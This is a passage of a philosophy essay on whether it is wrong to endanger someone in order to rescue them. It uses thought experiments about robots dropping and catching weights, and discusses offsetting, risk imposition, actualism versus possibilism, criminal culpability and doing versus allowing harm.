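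Usually the person in danger doesn't know who created it. In a blog post, Pruss (2025) suggests that the duty of gratitude can be a burden, which gives a benefactor some reason, though often an insufficient one, not to help a person who doesn't want it. He adds that a virtuous person would find being grateful a joy. A deceived man takes on this burden by mistake, and it may be heavy. *Reciprocity, Inequality, and Unsuccessful Rescues* argues that a rescue beyond the call of duty can place the rescued person under a duty to bear risks for the rescuer's sake. Someone who wrongly believes he has this duty might one day risk his life for the person who endangered him. If he learns the truth, he will discover that he never owed that person gratitude for the rescue.

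### Four moral theories on the two robots

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they find no difference between the two catches at T2. They have a good argument, since nobody can undo the drop by then, and a theory that gave guilty agents less reason to make the catch would get people killed. They condemn the drop itself because leaving the weight on the shelf is almost always safer. But if the risk is one in ten million and a large crowd will enjoy the spectacle, dropping the weight might have the best results. A consequentialist can reply that agents who trust their own calculations will too often be wrong, as the volunteer arsonists were, and should follow a strict rule against staging rescues. That may well be good advice, but the man under the weight seems to have a complaint that doesn't depend on how often other people misjudge the risks.

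Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and Kantians can object that a robot that stages a rescue for applause does this to the man. Its plan needs someone to be in danger, whereas the passing robot would have been happy to find the chair empty. The man also couldn't have agreed to the plan if it worked only as long as he didn't know about it. This explains why a staged rescue is especially insulting, but not everything that is wrong with dropping the weight. A robot that drops weights to practise catching them, and doesn't care whether anyone is underneath, isn't using the man at all, yet it treats him hardly any better. A Kantian would have to object to that robot on other grounds, such as its indifference to his life.

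T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. It compares individual complaints without adding them together. The man under the weight objects to a risk of death, while the robot, if forbidden to drop things on people, can object only to losing some praise. The crowd's enjoyment doesn't justify the drop, because no single spectator would lose much without it. But a complaint about risk is weaker when the risk is smaller. Suppose a town let its firefighters stage rare and nearly harmless rescues, and everyone became safer because the crews stayed in practice. Each resident might then have reason to accept the scheme. A contractualist who dislikes this result can point out that crews can practise on dummies, which gives the residents a reasonable objection.

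Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. A lifeguard who really cares about swimmers is content if nobody needs rescuing all summer. Someone who endangers a swimmer in order to rescue her wants to be a rescuer more than he wants her to be safe, so the rescue isn't an act of kindness, even if it looks like one. But motive doesn't reliably show whether an act is right. A vain bystander who rescues someone only because he is being filmed still does the right thing, and a kind but careless swimming teacher may act wrongly. Virtue ethicists can accept both points and still deny that the vain bystander has earned much admiration.

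### Does the catch cancel the drop?

A defender of the second robot might say that it took away the man's safety and then gave it back, which is morally the same as doing nothing. Philosophers have examined this kind of reasoning mainly in discussing climate change. People who offset their emissions put carbon dioxide into the air and then pay for a matching reduction. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, rejects the claim that someone who does this is in the same moral position as someone who never emitted. That claim implies that an average American could emit more than 14 tonnes a year without guilt by paying about $210.

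*Offsetting Harm* (Deigan 2021) offers clear test cases. B's machine is about to give C a painful zap, which hurts more the more weight there is on a scale. The scale holds seven pounds. If A adds another pound, A wrongs C. But if A adds a red one-pound weight and removes a blue one, the scale still holds seven pounds and C has no complaint. In a third case, A stops B's zap altogether and then zaps C at the same voltage. C is again no worse off than if A had not intervened, but A has clearly done wrong. Deigan suggests that we must avoid making a positive net contribution to a particular harm. Swapping the weights contributes nothing overall to B's zap, whereas the replacement zap is entirely A's doing. On this view, a robot that stops someone else from dropping a weight may not then drop one itself and let it land.

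In the scale case, the red weight keeps pressing down after A removes the blue one, so for Deigan A's act still does harm, and the swap only makes up for it. A robot that catches the weight it dropped instead prevents that weight from doing any harm. Deigan compares this kind of prevention with unloading a gun before pulling the trigger. The comparison doesn't help the robot's defender, because the order of events is different. Pulling the trigger of an unloaded gun endangers nobody, while the falling weight endangers the man until the robot catches it. Firing a loaded gun and then pushing the victim out of the way would be a closer match.

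For that reason, the work on offsetting risks is more useful here than the work on offsetting harms. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) argue that pairing an act that raises a risk with one that lowers it equally can sometimes make the whole course of conduct permissible. In their main example, people downstream drink from a river that motorboats pollute. Meg takes her boat out and runs a toxin extractor at the same time, so the expected level of toxin stays the same. In a later reply to a critic, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, they explain that Meg imposes no risk because she worsens nobody's prospect. A person's prospect consists of the possible outcomes, how bad each would be, and how likely each is on the evidence the agent should have.

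If the robot were certain to catch the weight, the man's prospect would be as good after the drop as before. With any real chance of failure or a change of mind, the delay makes it worse. Barry and Cullity accept that carbon offsets often work late too, but calculate that this matters little. The philosopher John Broome estimated that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total, assuming the gas stays in the air for more than a thousand years. If the offsets take effect a year late on average, only about a thousandth of the harm remains, or some four hours of life. In a staged rescue, however, all of the danger falls in the delay between T1 and T2.

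Barry and Cullity also don't count some reductions as offsets. Berkey (2024), in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, discusses two of their cases. In one, the people downstream pay a man to remove 100 units of toxin. He does so, then puts 100 units back by going boating. He already owed them the removal, so it can't make up for the boat trip. Similarly, a firefighter who has put out ten fires owed the town that work, so it can't make up for a fire he sets. In the other case, a man pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a boat trip, then takes an equally polluting trip himself. Barry and Cullity don't count Ned's cancelled trip as offsetting the man's own.

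Berkey finds Barry and Cullity's second rule too strict. Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units, and a boater who will add 100 has $100 to spend. If he spends it all on extraction, Ned goes out too and the river ends with 1,100 units. If he pays Ned $50 to stay at home and spends $50 on extraction, it ends with 1,050. The rule permits only the first option, even though the second leaves the river cleaner. Berkey would instead require the boater to spend at least what full extraction costs, in whichever way most reduces the risk to the people downstream. He thinks nobody may use other people's wrongful plans to make their own risky conduct easier to justify. That principle also covers a bodyguard who scares off a real attacker and then feels entitled to stage an attack of his own.

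The benefit normally has to go to the same people, too. Barry and Cullity contrast Meg with Greg, who boats on her river but runs his extractor in a different one. Greg makes one group of people less safe and another group safer, and it is hard to see how he could justify this to the first group. An arsonist who fits free smoke alarms in the next street is in the same position. Berkey's *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* allows that someone who has wronged unjustly privileged people may sometimes do better to help others in greater need than to compensate the people they wronged. But that view is about what to do after a wrong, and it doesn't make the wrong permissible.

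Some philosophers deny that Meg's conduct is permissible, even within one river. In *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, Hill imagines a gun with a switch that dissolves other people's bullets in mid-air. A man fires it into a crowd out of curiosity, with the switch on just long enough to save one person for each one he kills. Hill argues that if Meg's conduct is permissible then so is this man's, which is absurd. On Hill's view, both should have prevented harm without causing any. Someone who stages a rescue can't follow that advice, because without the danger they create there would be no one to rescue. But Hill also objects that Meg and the gunman impose a serious risk for a trivial pleasure they could easily have had more safely. That objection applies fully to an agent that endangers someone for praise.

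For Byrne, in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die*, it matters a great deal whether someone alters an existing risk or creates a new one. Suppose a gunslinger is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and eight chambers. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers and then steals a bullet, so Ben's chance of being shot goes from 4/8 to 4/6 and back down to 3/6. Byrne thinks she hasn't wronged Ben, even if he dies, because she only altered a risk he already faced. But if Annie fires a bullet into the air, stops someone else from doing the same, and kills Ben with hers, she has wronged him. Like a staged rescuer, she created a new risk that she would kill him, and reducing another risk doesn't make up for that if he dies.

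Byrne also considers when we should judge two acts as one. A customer who puts $10 in a charity shop's honesty box and takes a $10 dress has bought it. If she gives $10 on Monday and takes the dress on Friday, she has made a donation and committed a theft. A robot that drops a weight and fully intends to catch it is more like a customer who takes the dress, meaning to come back with the money. She may well come back, but until she does the shop has neither the dress nor the money.

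### When someone may stage a danger

Some people put others in danger, stand by to avert the harm, and do nothing wrong. For example, a mountain rescue team might bury a volunteer in a snow hole so that its dogs can practise finding people. She knows the risks and has agreed to them. Burying a passing skier without consent would be seriously wrong, however skilled the dogs were. The volunteer's consent can justify the danger even if she gains nothing from the exercise, but it doesn't excuse needless danger. If the dogs would learn just as much from a scented dummy, the team is being careless with her life.

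A six-year-old learning to swim can't give that sort of consent, so her teacher needs a different justification for letting go of her in deep water. He can say that she will be much safer near water for the rest of her life, and that she won't find out she can float while somebody is holding her up. Deigan's remarks about surgery show how demanding this justification is. A doctor may amputate a patient's leg without permission if this is needed to save the patient's life, but not if it only saves the other leg. He also may not take a leg for his own purposes and then save the patient's life with an unrelated operation. So the benefit must be large, go to the person in danger, and require the danger. A father might grease a ladder and wait below to catch his son, so that the boy will learn to check ladders. He fails the last condition, because he could have demonstrated the risk with a sandbag.

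Controlled burning is harder to classify. Foresters set fire to undergrowth in cool, damp weather, with crews ready to put it out, and they may do so despite objections from people who live nearby. But the dry undergrowth already endangered those residents, and a well-planned burn exposes them to a small risk in spring to spare them a larger one in summer. That seems enough to justify the burn without everyone's agreement, at least where machines or grazing animals couldn't clear the ground as well.

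In all these cases the rescuers would rather there were no danger. The mountain team would prefer snow that couldn't suffocate anyone, and the teacher would prefer water that couldn't drown a child. A nearby rescuer lowers the risk but doesn't justify taking it. Justifying it requires consent or, when a person can't be asked or a public hazard affects everyone, a substantial benefit to the people in danger that nobody can provide more safely. Someone who stages a rescue for praise usually has neither, and he could win the same praise more safely by faking the danger.

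### Faking the danger

Suppose a man pays an actor to snatch a woman's bag so that he can chase the thief and bring it back. The actor is harmless and would have returned the bag anyway, so the man does nothing for her by recovering it, even if we count only from the moment it was taken. Someone who creates a real danger and then rescues her from it at least prevents a harm that was about to happen. But the man with the actor has also exposed her to less danger. She can complain of the lie, the fright and whatever he gains by them, such as a reward, her trust or an evening in her company.

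Most staged rescuers tell much the same lie as the man with the actor, but they also create a real danger, so their conduct is usually worse. If he confesses on the spot, before the woman has thanked him or given him anything, he has only played a nasty practical joke. A man who pushed her into a river has still put her life at risk, even if he confesses while pulling her out.

Because the wrong lies in the deceit, agreeing in advance to be deceived can remove the wrong. Office workers who accept unannounced fire drills as part of the job have agreed to be fooled occasionally, and a lifeguard on a training course can expect an instructor to fake a drowning. A passer-by who sees the faked drowning has not agreed to be deceived, and if he dives in to help and gets into difficulty, the pretence has put him in real danger.

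## Is it wrong to endanger someone if one expects to avert the harm?

Suppose the man at the workbench is wearing headphones. The robot drops the weight over his head, catches it, puts it back on the shelf and never mentions it. He feels no pain or fear, and his life goes on as it would have otherwise. If the robot has done something wrong, the wrong must be the danger itself. But if the robot was sure that it would catch the weight, its defender may deny that there was any danger.

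### The man who never finds out

The simplest explanation would be that risk is itself a harm. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, without his noticing her. Rowe names Claire Finkelstein among the philosophers who think that imposing a risk can itself harm someone. If Finkelstein is right, Beth can harm Adam without changing anything he feels or does, and the drop can harm the man in headphones.

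It isn't obvious what that harm would be. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes the claim that risk has harmful consequences from the claim that being at risk already makes a person's life go worse, for instance by frustrating a preference. A man who never finds out about the risk can't suffer from worry, so his complaint would have to be that it frustrated his preference not to sit under falling weights. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, argues that unwanted risks can harm people in roughly this way, but concedes that the view is widely unpopular.

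One difficulty is that people mostly want to avoid risk because they want to avoid injury. A walker without an umbrella hopes it won't rain because she doesn't want to get wet, so she loses nothing if it rains while she is indoors. Similarly, if a man wants no weights falling towards him only because he doesn't want them to land on him, he loses nothing when the robot catches the weight. Perhaps the drop would harm someone who dislikes risk for its own sake. But it would be strange if the robot harmed him and not the colleague at the next bench, when it had treated them identically.

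Stephen Perry, in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, holds that risk is not a harm in itself. This fits the case of the catch, since the man has as many years left to live as if the weight had never moved. Perry also argues that deciding whether someone has imposed a risk is partly a moral matter, because we first have to decide which assumptions to judge it by. It would be wrong to judge the drop from the standpoint of someone who could see the future. That person would say the man in headphones was never at risk, because the robot was going to succeed, but the same reasoning would clear every drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone.

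Negligence law also treats harm and risk differently. Someone who was endangered but not harmed normally gets no damages, so the man in headphones would probably get none, at least for negligence. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023; a different Perry) challenges this rule.

He may still have a complaint. If he came across the security footage years later, he would probably be angry. Bowen takes this kind of reaction to suggest that putting people at risk violates their rights, even if they come to no harm. The evidence is modest, because some of the anger might come from the thought that it could happen again. It would be stronger if the man stayed angry after learning that the factory had scrapped the robot. Bowen also notes that such cases are awkward for the popular theory that people have rights because of their interests, since the drop did not affect this man's interests.

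John Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk on people wrongs them by narrowing their safe options. Someone who lays traps across a field limits where other people can safely walk, even if nobody walks there. According to a 2013 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Oberdiek accepts that an unnoticed risk may not affect a person's "experiential or biological life", but thinks it may affect her "normative life". The reviewer objects that saying such a risk "limits" anything is only a metaphor.

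This objection has some merit. The man in headphones had the option of staying at his bench and did so unharmed, but for about a second he lost the option of staying there safely. How much he lost depends on how likely the catch was, because a trap whose owner stands by with a reliable off switch leaves the path nearly as safe as before. The loss also seems too small to explain how bad the drop is. Locking the workshop door would have taken away more of his options, and few people would think that worse than dropping a weight towards his head.

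Placani's *When the Risk of Harm Harms* is about intentionally imposing risks on people without their consent, which most staged rescuers do. Placani argues that when such a risk denies a person's moral status, it sets back his interest in dignity and so harms him as well as wronging him. This applies even if he never finds out, just as reading someone's diary can insult him without his knowledge. But the robot insults the man by treating him as someone it may endanger for a trick, which is an insult only if it may not do so. The appeal to dignity therefore seems to assume that the drop is wrong instead of explaining why.

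People can't have a right against all risk, because then nobody would be allowed to drive a car or carry a hot pan past a guest. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two replies. One is that a risk violates the right only above some threshold. The other is that every risk infringes the right, but some infringements are permissible as long as the person imposing the risk owes compensation. A threshold based on probability alone would allow a sufficiently skilful robot to drop weights on people repeatedly. It seems better to consider the reason for the risk as well. Drivers endanger one another slightly for a practice that benefits nearly all of them, while the man in headphones gains nothing from the drop.

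So the robot can wrong the man without harming him, as long as it really did put him at risk.

### May the robot count on itself?

The robot's defender can reply that the robot didn't endanger the person, because it was always going to catch the weight. This reply treats the robot's later choice as settled. Johnson (2021), in *When Provocation Is No Excuse*, distinguishes risks by what comes between an act and the harm. If someone sets fire to a sleeping person's house, only natural causes come between the two. If he lends his car keys to a drunk friend, the harm depends on what the friend does. If he carries a loaded gun, nearly all the risk to others is self-mediated, because it depends on his own later decisions.

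The falling weight carries both natural and self-mediated risk, since the arm may jam or the robot may change its mind. It is also more dangerous than the holstered gun in one respect, because it will hit the man unless the robot later acts, whereas the gun is very unlikely to hurt anyone unless its owner later draws it.

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether people should take their own future failings into account when deciding what to do now. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the debate its standard example in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it, so it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, even though nothing would stop him from doing so. That would be worse than if he declined and a less expert reviewer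 took over.

Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he should decline, because the value of accepting depends on what he would actually do next. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting and writing is the best thing he can do. Both views face objections, since possibilists recommend a step that leads to the worst outcome and actualists excuse him from a job because he is lazy. Jackson and Pargetter add that he ought to accept *and* write the review, even though he ought not to accept, which is puzzling because he can't do both without accepting.

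Actualists excuse the professor from a task, but they are stricter than possibilists about the weight. Suppose a robot could catch the weight perfectly but would in fact let it land. An actualist says the robot mustn't drop it. A possibilist has less to object to, since the robot can drop the weight, catch it and leave the man unhurt. She could say that leaving the weight on the shelf is just as good for him. But if the arm can't fail and a crowd would enjoy the trick, she seems to have to permit the drop on outcomes alone.

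Actualists have trouble with a different robot, one that will get frustrated and throw a hammer at the man if it doesn't drop the weight. The hammer is more likely to kill him, so actualists seem to have to recommend dropping the weight, even though the robot could do neither. An agent shouldn't be permitted to endanger someone just because it would otherwise do something worse. The actualist's warning against dropping the weight is still right for the robot that will let it land, because that robot can follow the warning by leaving the weight alone.

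Johnson (2016) argues in *Self-Mediated Risk in Criminal Law* that actualism better captures the morality behind criminal law, although the court cases seem at first to favour possibilism. American prosecutors can charge someone with reckless endangerment for creating a serious danger even if no harm follows, but Johnson acknowledges that courts don't base the charge on the chance that the defendant will later choose to hurt someone. In a 2010 New York case, a man tried to shoot someone, reloaded while aiming at him, and then struggled with him for the rifle. The appeal court found a grave risk of death because the rifle might have gone off by accident. It did not rely on the obvious possibility that he would fire it again on purpose.

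Johnson's main reply is an invented case. Trish goes four-wheeling in a blizzard, gets stuck, and breaks into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death. Freezing gives her a good justification for breaking in. Johnson thinks nearly everyone would still hold her criminally liable, so her fault must lie in having set out. But apart from the danger to Trish herself, the only danger in setting out was that she would later choose to break into somebody's property. Her neighbour Todd considered the same trip but stayed at home to avoid that danger, so excusing Trish would hold her to a lower legal standard than Todd.

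This is only as persuasive as the judgement that Trish deserves punishment. Someone who thinks she should just pay for the door and go home can accept the story without becoming an actualist.

Johnson also has an argument that doesn't depend on Trish. Possibilists say that we shouldn't predict an agent's future conduct because the agent controls it. Johnson replies that the robot will control at T2 what it does then, but doesn't yet have that control at T1, when it must decide what to do. At T1 it can only make a plan, and plans sometimes fail. Johnson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, who points out that we shouldn't lend a car to a friend if we suspect he will drive it drunk, and that we should take our own future mistakes into account in the same way.

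Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler (later Kimberly Kessler Ferzan) disagreed in 1997, writing that a defendant can't treat his own future choices as "matters subject to his prediction". They had a point, because a robot that estimates it will probably let the man die, as though the outcome were not up to it, is avoiding a decision it ought to make. But it can firmly resolve to catch the weight and still recognise that it has broken resolutions before.

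Johnson gives the real example of Michael Drejka, who had good reason to recognise this. In 2018 Drejka shot and killed Markeis McGlockton, who was unarmed, outside a Florida convenience store. Drejka had been yelling at McGlockton's girlfriend about where she had parked, and McGlockton had come out of the store and shoved him to the ground. Drejka had threatened to shoot people before, and had told a store owner, "I cannot help it. I get myself in trouble." A court convicted him of manslaughter. Johnson argues convincingly that Drejka should have considered his temper when he chose to carry a gun that day.

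Still, the law usually waits until a self-mediated risk has led to something harmful, though there are exceptions, such as laws that forbid convicted felons to own guns. Johnson defends this waiting, so he gives a better argument for blaming a robot for the drop after the weight has hit someone than for prosecuting it after every catch.

### The last act

Alexander and Ferzan later took the opposite view of self-mediated risk in their theory of criminal law. In *When Are Inchoate Crimes Culpable and Why?* (2009), a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability*, they hold that a person acts culpably only when he releases a risk that he believes he can no longer control "through exercise of reason and will alone". Lawyers call this the last act view. On this view, a man who creeps up behind his victim and points a loaded gun, but runs away when he hears a siren, deserves no punishment, because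 he could still have changed his mind at any point before pulling the trigger.

Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, a review of the book, describes some of the book's reasons for its position. One is that the criminal law aims to give people reasons to behave well, so it can still influence someone who hasn't yet released the risk. Others are that intentions are often conditional and that people may have only a vague idea of the risks they are taking. Simons takes these arguments seriously but calls the position "precariously proximate to the precipice of the preposterous".

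On the last act view, a robot that is sure it will catch the weight seems not to be culpable for dropping it. When the robot lets go, it believes that it still controls whether the man gets hurt. If it catches the weight, it has never released a risk that it thought was out of its control. If it changes its mind, any culpability arises at T2, when it passes up its last chance to catch the weight. In *The Locus of Culpability*, Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2009) ask whether failures to act can be culpable, given that they can't themselves create risks. Alexander and Ferzan accept that someone who created a danger can be liable for failing to remove it, so they can condemn the robot for letting the weight land, but not for dropping it.

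Culpability depends on whether the agent believes there is any chance of failure. The robot needs a working arm, as well as reason and will, to stop a falling weight, but a driver likewise needs working brakes. By Simons's account, Alexander and Ferzan would clear a driver who speeds round a blind bend, confident that he can stop in time. Alexander and Ferzan say that even Superman would be culpable for firing a gun, since kryptonite might suddenly appear and keep him from stopping the bullet. Simons replies that on their own theory Superman is culpable only if he is aware of that chance.

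This gives the last act view a strange consequence. Alexander and Ferzan think an agent needs good enough reasons for any risk it knowingly releases, however small. So a robot that drops a weight for applause acts culpably if it knows it misses one weight in a million, but not if it misses far more often and has never considered that it might. Alexander and Ferzan might reply that their theory concerns what deserves punishment, and that a drop can be wrong even if nobody deserves punishment for it. That is a fair reply, but it means the last act view can't establish that a robot may drop the weight.

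### The child in the bath

Alexander and Ferzan offer a difficult test of their own theory. Sam and Ruth, a self-absorbed couple, are giving a dinner party for people who could help their careers. They put their small child in the bathtub and turn on the water, then go downstairs when the first guests arrive. They know the child will be in grave danger if they don't come back, and they correctly believe they have plenty of time to return. But they become so intent on making a good impression that they forget the child, with tragic results.

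Sam and Ruth don't want there to be any danger, so this isn't a staged rescue. But they do create a danger at T1 and rely on themselves to remove it at T2. They fail to go back upstairs because they forget, not because they are unable to or decide not to.

Alexander and Ferzan conclude that Sam and Ruth don't deserve punishment. When the couple went downstairs, they thought the risk was no greater than that of leaving a child with a sitter. Once they had forgotten the child, they could not make themselves remember. So they never knowingly took a serious risk.

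Simons thinks this argument requires too much awareness. Alexander and Ferzan accept that a driver who runs a red light with only a vague sense of danger can count as aware of the specific risks, because she would recognise them if she thought for a second. But they would treat a driver who looks down to change a CD as merely careless, though he would also recognise the danger if he thought for a second. Simons sees only a difference of degree between bringing half-conscious knowledge to mind and remembering something one has just forgotten. He agrees that nobody can stay constantly alert to every risk, and that not every lapse should be a crime. He wants to ask what people can notice and how much we can fairly expect of them.

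Simons also changes the story so that Sam and Ruth do remember the child. They assure each other that they would hear a splash or a scream if anything went wrong, and carry on talking to their guests. This is a terrible inference, and Simons supposes they make it because they care too much about their social standing. But they sincerely believe the child is safe, so Alexander and Ferzan would have to clear them again. This version is closer to the case of the robot that is sure of its catch, because the robot's confidence may come from equally bad reasoning.

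In *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, Walen (2010) calls the theory "overly exculpatory". He describes a man with a gun who chases someone through a crowd, trying to get a clean shot, and eventually loses him. On the last act view, this man is culpable only for frightening people, which makes him morally equivalent to a practical joker with a realistic toy gun. Walen also discusses a parent who leaves a child in the bath to answer the door without realising that this is dangerous. A reasonably attentive person would have learned about the danger beforehand, so Walen looks for the parent's fault in earlier choices.

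Sam and Ruth knew the bath was dangerous but overlooked how easily they might get distracted. An actualist can say they should have allowed for this before going downstairs. Alexander and Ferzan can sometimes say so too. In another of their examples, a driver notices that his brakes are soft and knows he is likely to forget about them by morning. If he doesn't write himself a note, he may be reckless. Sam and Ruth would be in a similar position if it had occurred to them that they might forget the child.

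Alexander and Ferzan let the driver predict his own forgetting but don't let an agent predict its own choices, presumably because forgetting is involuntary, like a jammed joint, while an agent can decide not to change its mind. On that reading, a robot should count the chance that its arm or memory will fail but not the chance that it will choose to let the man under the weight die, though the man has no reason to care about this distinction.

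### What the failure rates add up to

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose the robot fails to catch one weight in 100. The chance that it catches 50 in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5 per cent, so 50 drops carry about a 39.5 per cent chance of at least one injury. This assumes that the drops are independent, but failures caused by a worn joint may cluster.

Now suppose that the robot also changes its mind once in 20 drops. The man escapes only if the robot still wants to catch the weight and manages to do so, so the risk per drop is

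1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0595,

or about 6 per cent. Over 50 drops, the chance of at least one injury rises to about 95 per cent. The different views would have the robot use different figures when deciding whether to let go.

| View | Risk in one drop | Risk over 50 drops | What the robot leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actualism | 5.95% | 95.3% | Nothing |
| Possibilism | 1% | 39.5% | Changes of mind, because it can avoid them |
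| Last act view, if the robot knows that it sometimes misses | 1% | 39.5% | Changes of mind, because it still controls them |
| Last act view, if the robot is sure of its catch | 0% | 0% | Every failure, because it doesn't believe it will fail |

The actualist's figure applies only if the robot doesn't know whether it will change its mind this time. If it knew it would change its mind, the figure would be 100 per cent.

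Theories about what risk does to the victim also support using the 5.95 per cent figure. If risk harms the man or takes away a safe option, it does so whether the danger is that the robot's arm will fail or that the robot will change its mind. Perry would say that the drop does no harm if the robot catches the man, but that doesn't settle which figure the robot should use beforehand. Simons would judge the robot by what a reasonable agent would infer from what the robot knows. A robot that knew it had changed its mind once in every 20 drops could therefore hardly claim to be sure that it would go through with the catch.

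With these figures, an actualist and a possibilist would probably both forbid a trick done for applause, since a 1 per cent chance of crushing someone is far too high. They disagree more as the arm improves. If the robot missed only one weight in a million but still changed its mind once in 20 drops, a possibilist would count almost no risk, while an actualist would still count 5 per cent. Calvin's robot is like this, since it is practically certain to be able to catch the weight.

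A robot could also easily mistake a 6 per cent risk for no risk. It would have about a 54 per cent chance of catching its first ten weights, so it could learn very little from a perfect record over ten drops. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 100 drops, it would need about 300 catches in a row. A record from quiet days may not apply when somebody has just insulted the robot, because an insult can affect its will to catch the weight even if its arm works as well as before.

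An agent that can't be sure what it will do later can often arrange for less to depend on it. The robot could fix a net over the man's head before dropping the weight, so that he would be safe even if the robot changed its mind. That would spoil the trick, since the audience would see that he didn't need rescuing. Sam and Ruth had no such reason to hesitate, because they could have turned off the tap in a few seconds and lost nothing by it.

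## What does an agent owe to a person it has endangered?

Once the robot has let go of the weight, it has created the danger, but it still has about a second to prevent the harm. Nearly everyone would say it must catch the weight. It is harder to say how this duty compares with a bystander's, and what the robot may do to other people, or must itself endure, to fulfill it.

### The poisoned teapot

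Philosophers have studied T2 mainly through a case devised by Jason Hanna (not the Hanna who defends the counterfactual account of harm). In the morning, an agent poisons a teapot. One person drinks from it at the same time every afternoon, and he will die unless she warns him. If she stays silent, she is failing to stop the poisoning from becoming a killing, rather than killing him by her silence, and so she lets herself do harm.

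Hanna gives two variants of the case. In the first, the agent has time either to warn her victim or to pull two strangers out of a pond. Intuitively, she should warn her victim, although someone who had nothing to do with the tea should presumably save the two strangers. In the second, two people are about to drink the tea, and the agent can reach them in time only by driving over a stranger lying on the road. Intuitively, she may not drive over the stranger, even though both of her victims will die if she doesn't.

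Ingmar Persson calls the first intuition the self-other divide, because it gives special importance to threats that come from the agent herself. He calls the second the present-self focus, because it gives special importance to what she does now. The two intuitions imply different answers about how bad her silence is.

| The agent's choice | If silence is as bad as doing harm | If silence is only as bad as allowing harm | The usual intuition |
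|---|---|---|---|
| Warn one victim or save two strangers | Warn the victim | Save the strangers | Warn the victim |
| Kill one stranger to reach two victims, or let the victims die | Kill the stranger | Let the victims die | Let the victims die |

Treating silence like doing harm fits only the first intuition, and treating it like allowing harm fits only the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Hanna argues that strategies that look promising for explaining one intuition tend to undermine the other. A utilitarian avoids this problem only by rejecting both intuitions. She would save the two strangers in the first variant and run over the one person in the second.

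Persson is suspicious of both intuitions. He finds it mysterious that the present should matter so much, and he thinks an agent who cares more about her own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's is somewhat self-indulgent. That charge seems unfair to a robot that catches the weight it dropped and lets another one fall. The robot may be trying to keep its record clean, but it may also have noticed that one of the two men is in danger only because of what it did.

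### Doing, allowing or something in between

One could treat the poisoning and the silence as a single long act of doing harm. That explains why the agent must put the victim before the strangers, but not why the agent must not kill the person on the road. Judith Jarvis Thomson and Fiona Woollard have suggested that starting a new threat is harder to justify than failing to stop an old one because we have more control over what we are doing now than over what we did earlier or will do later.

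One could also treat letting oneself do harm as a separate category, which Unruh calls "dallowing", though she doesn't find this option attractive. Someone who says that dallowing is worse than allowing harm but better than doing it still has to explain how much worse and how much better, and why.

Unruh considers these non-standard cases of allowing harm, because what the agent does at T2 determines whether her earlier act turns out to have been a killing. Unruh attributes the extra moral weight of allowing harm in these cases to special obligations. The agent wronged her victim when she put him at risk, and people who wrong others must make special efforts to prevent or make up for the harm. Similarly, a borrower should repay a lender before giving the money to charity, but he may not rob a passer-by to do so.

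Hanna rejects this explanation because it seems not to cover harms that an agent has yet to do. He imagines a person who will become violent in her sleep unless she buys an expensive drug. She would prevent more harm by giving the money away, yet it seems she should buy the drug, even though she hasn't wronged anyone so far. Unruh replies that we can have special obligations to people we foresee wronging. Someone who tends to drive home drunk should book a taxi before going out, even if donating the fare to a charity could have saved a life.

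The explanation also has to cover agents who did nothing wrong. Suppose one of the tea drinkers mislabelled a jar, so the agent put arsenic in the tea instead of sugar. Unruh thinks the agent, once she finds out, should still save the tea drinkers before any strangers. Unruh compares her with Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own but bears some responsibility for it. A reader who doesn't share that judgement can still accept Unruh's account of staged rescue, where the agent created the danger on purpose and usually wronged the victim by doing so.

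Which explanation is right matters for robots. Unruh also suggests that our own agency has special importance because each of us has a unique relationship to our own body and actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Frances Kamm's point that reasons based on an agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences, whereas reasons based on the victim's moral status apply to machines and humans alike. The man under the weight has the same claim to be saved whether or not the robot has experiences.

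### Two Buttons

Undoing a wrong can put people in danger. In Hanna's Two Buttons case, an agent started a threat last week that is about to kill five people. Five minutes ago she pressed button 1, which will save the five but kill someone else. She can now press button 2, which will cancel button 1's effects, so that the one lives and the five die. A robot would face an equivalent choice if it dropped a girder towards five workers, knocked it towards a sixth, and then had a chance to knock it back.

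According to the present-self focus, pressing button 1 was wrong. Hanna thinks anyone who accepts this should presumably also say that the agent must press button 2. It would be odd to forbid her to start a deadly process and then let her leave it running when she could easily stop it. Unruh thinks one can reject this conclusion, because pressing button 1 took the five out of danger and pressing button 2 would put them back in it.

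For Unruh, the number of lives at stake doesn't settle which group the agent should save. A strict enough duty to undo one's wrongs may require saving the smaller group, and so may a strict rule against recreating a danger. The agent's intentions don't settle it either, since the same problem arises whether the agent meant to kill everyone or no one. The appeal to control over the present also fails, because both threats already exist.

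Hanna suggests that the more recent threat may matter more. Unruh tests this with a case in which neither threat exists yet. The agent knows that she will endanger the five and later press button 1, and she can disable button 1 now. If nearness in time mattered, she should give priority to the threat to the five, which she will create sooner, and leave button 1 working so that it can save them. But disabling it seems permissible. Unruh concludes that our intuitions depend on the order of the threats, and that starting a new threat seems worse than failing to stop an earlier one.

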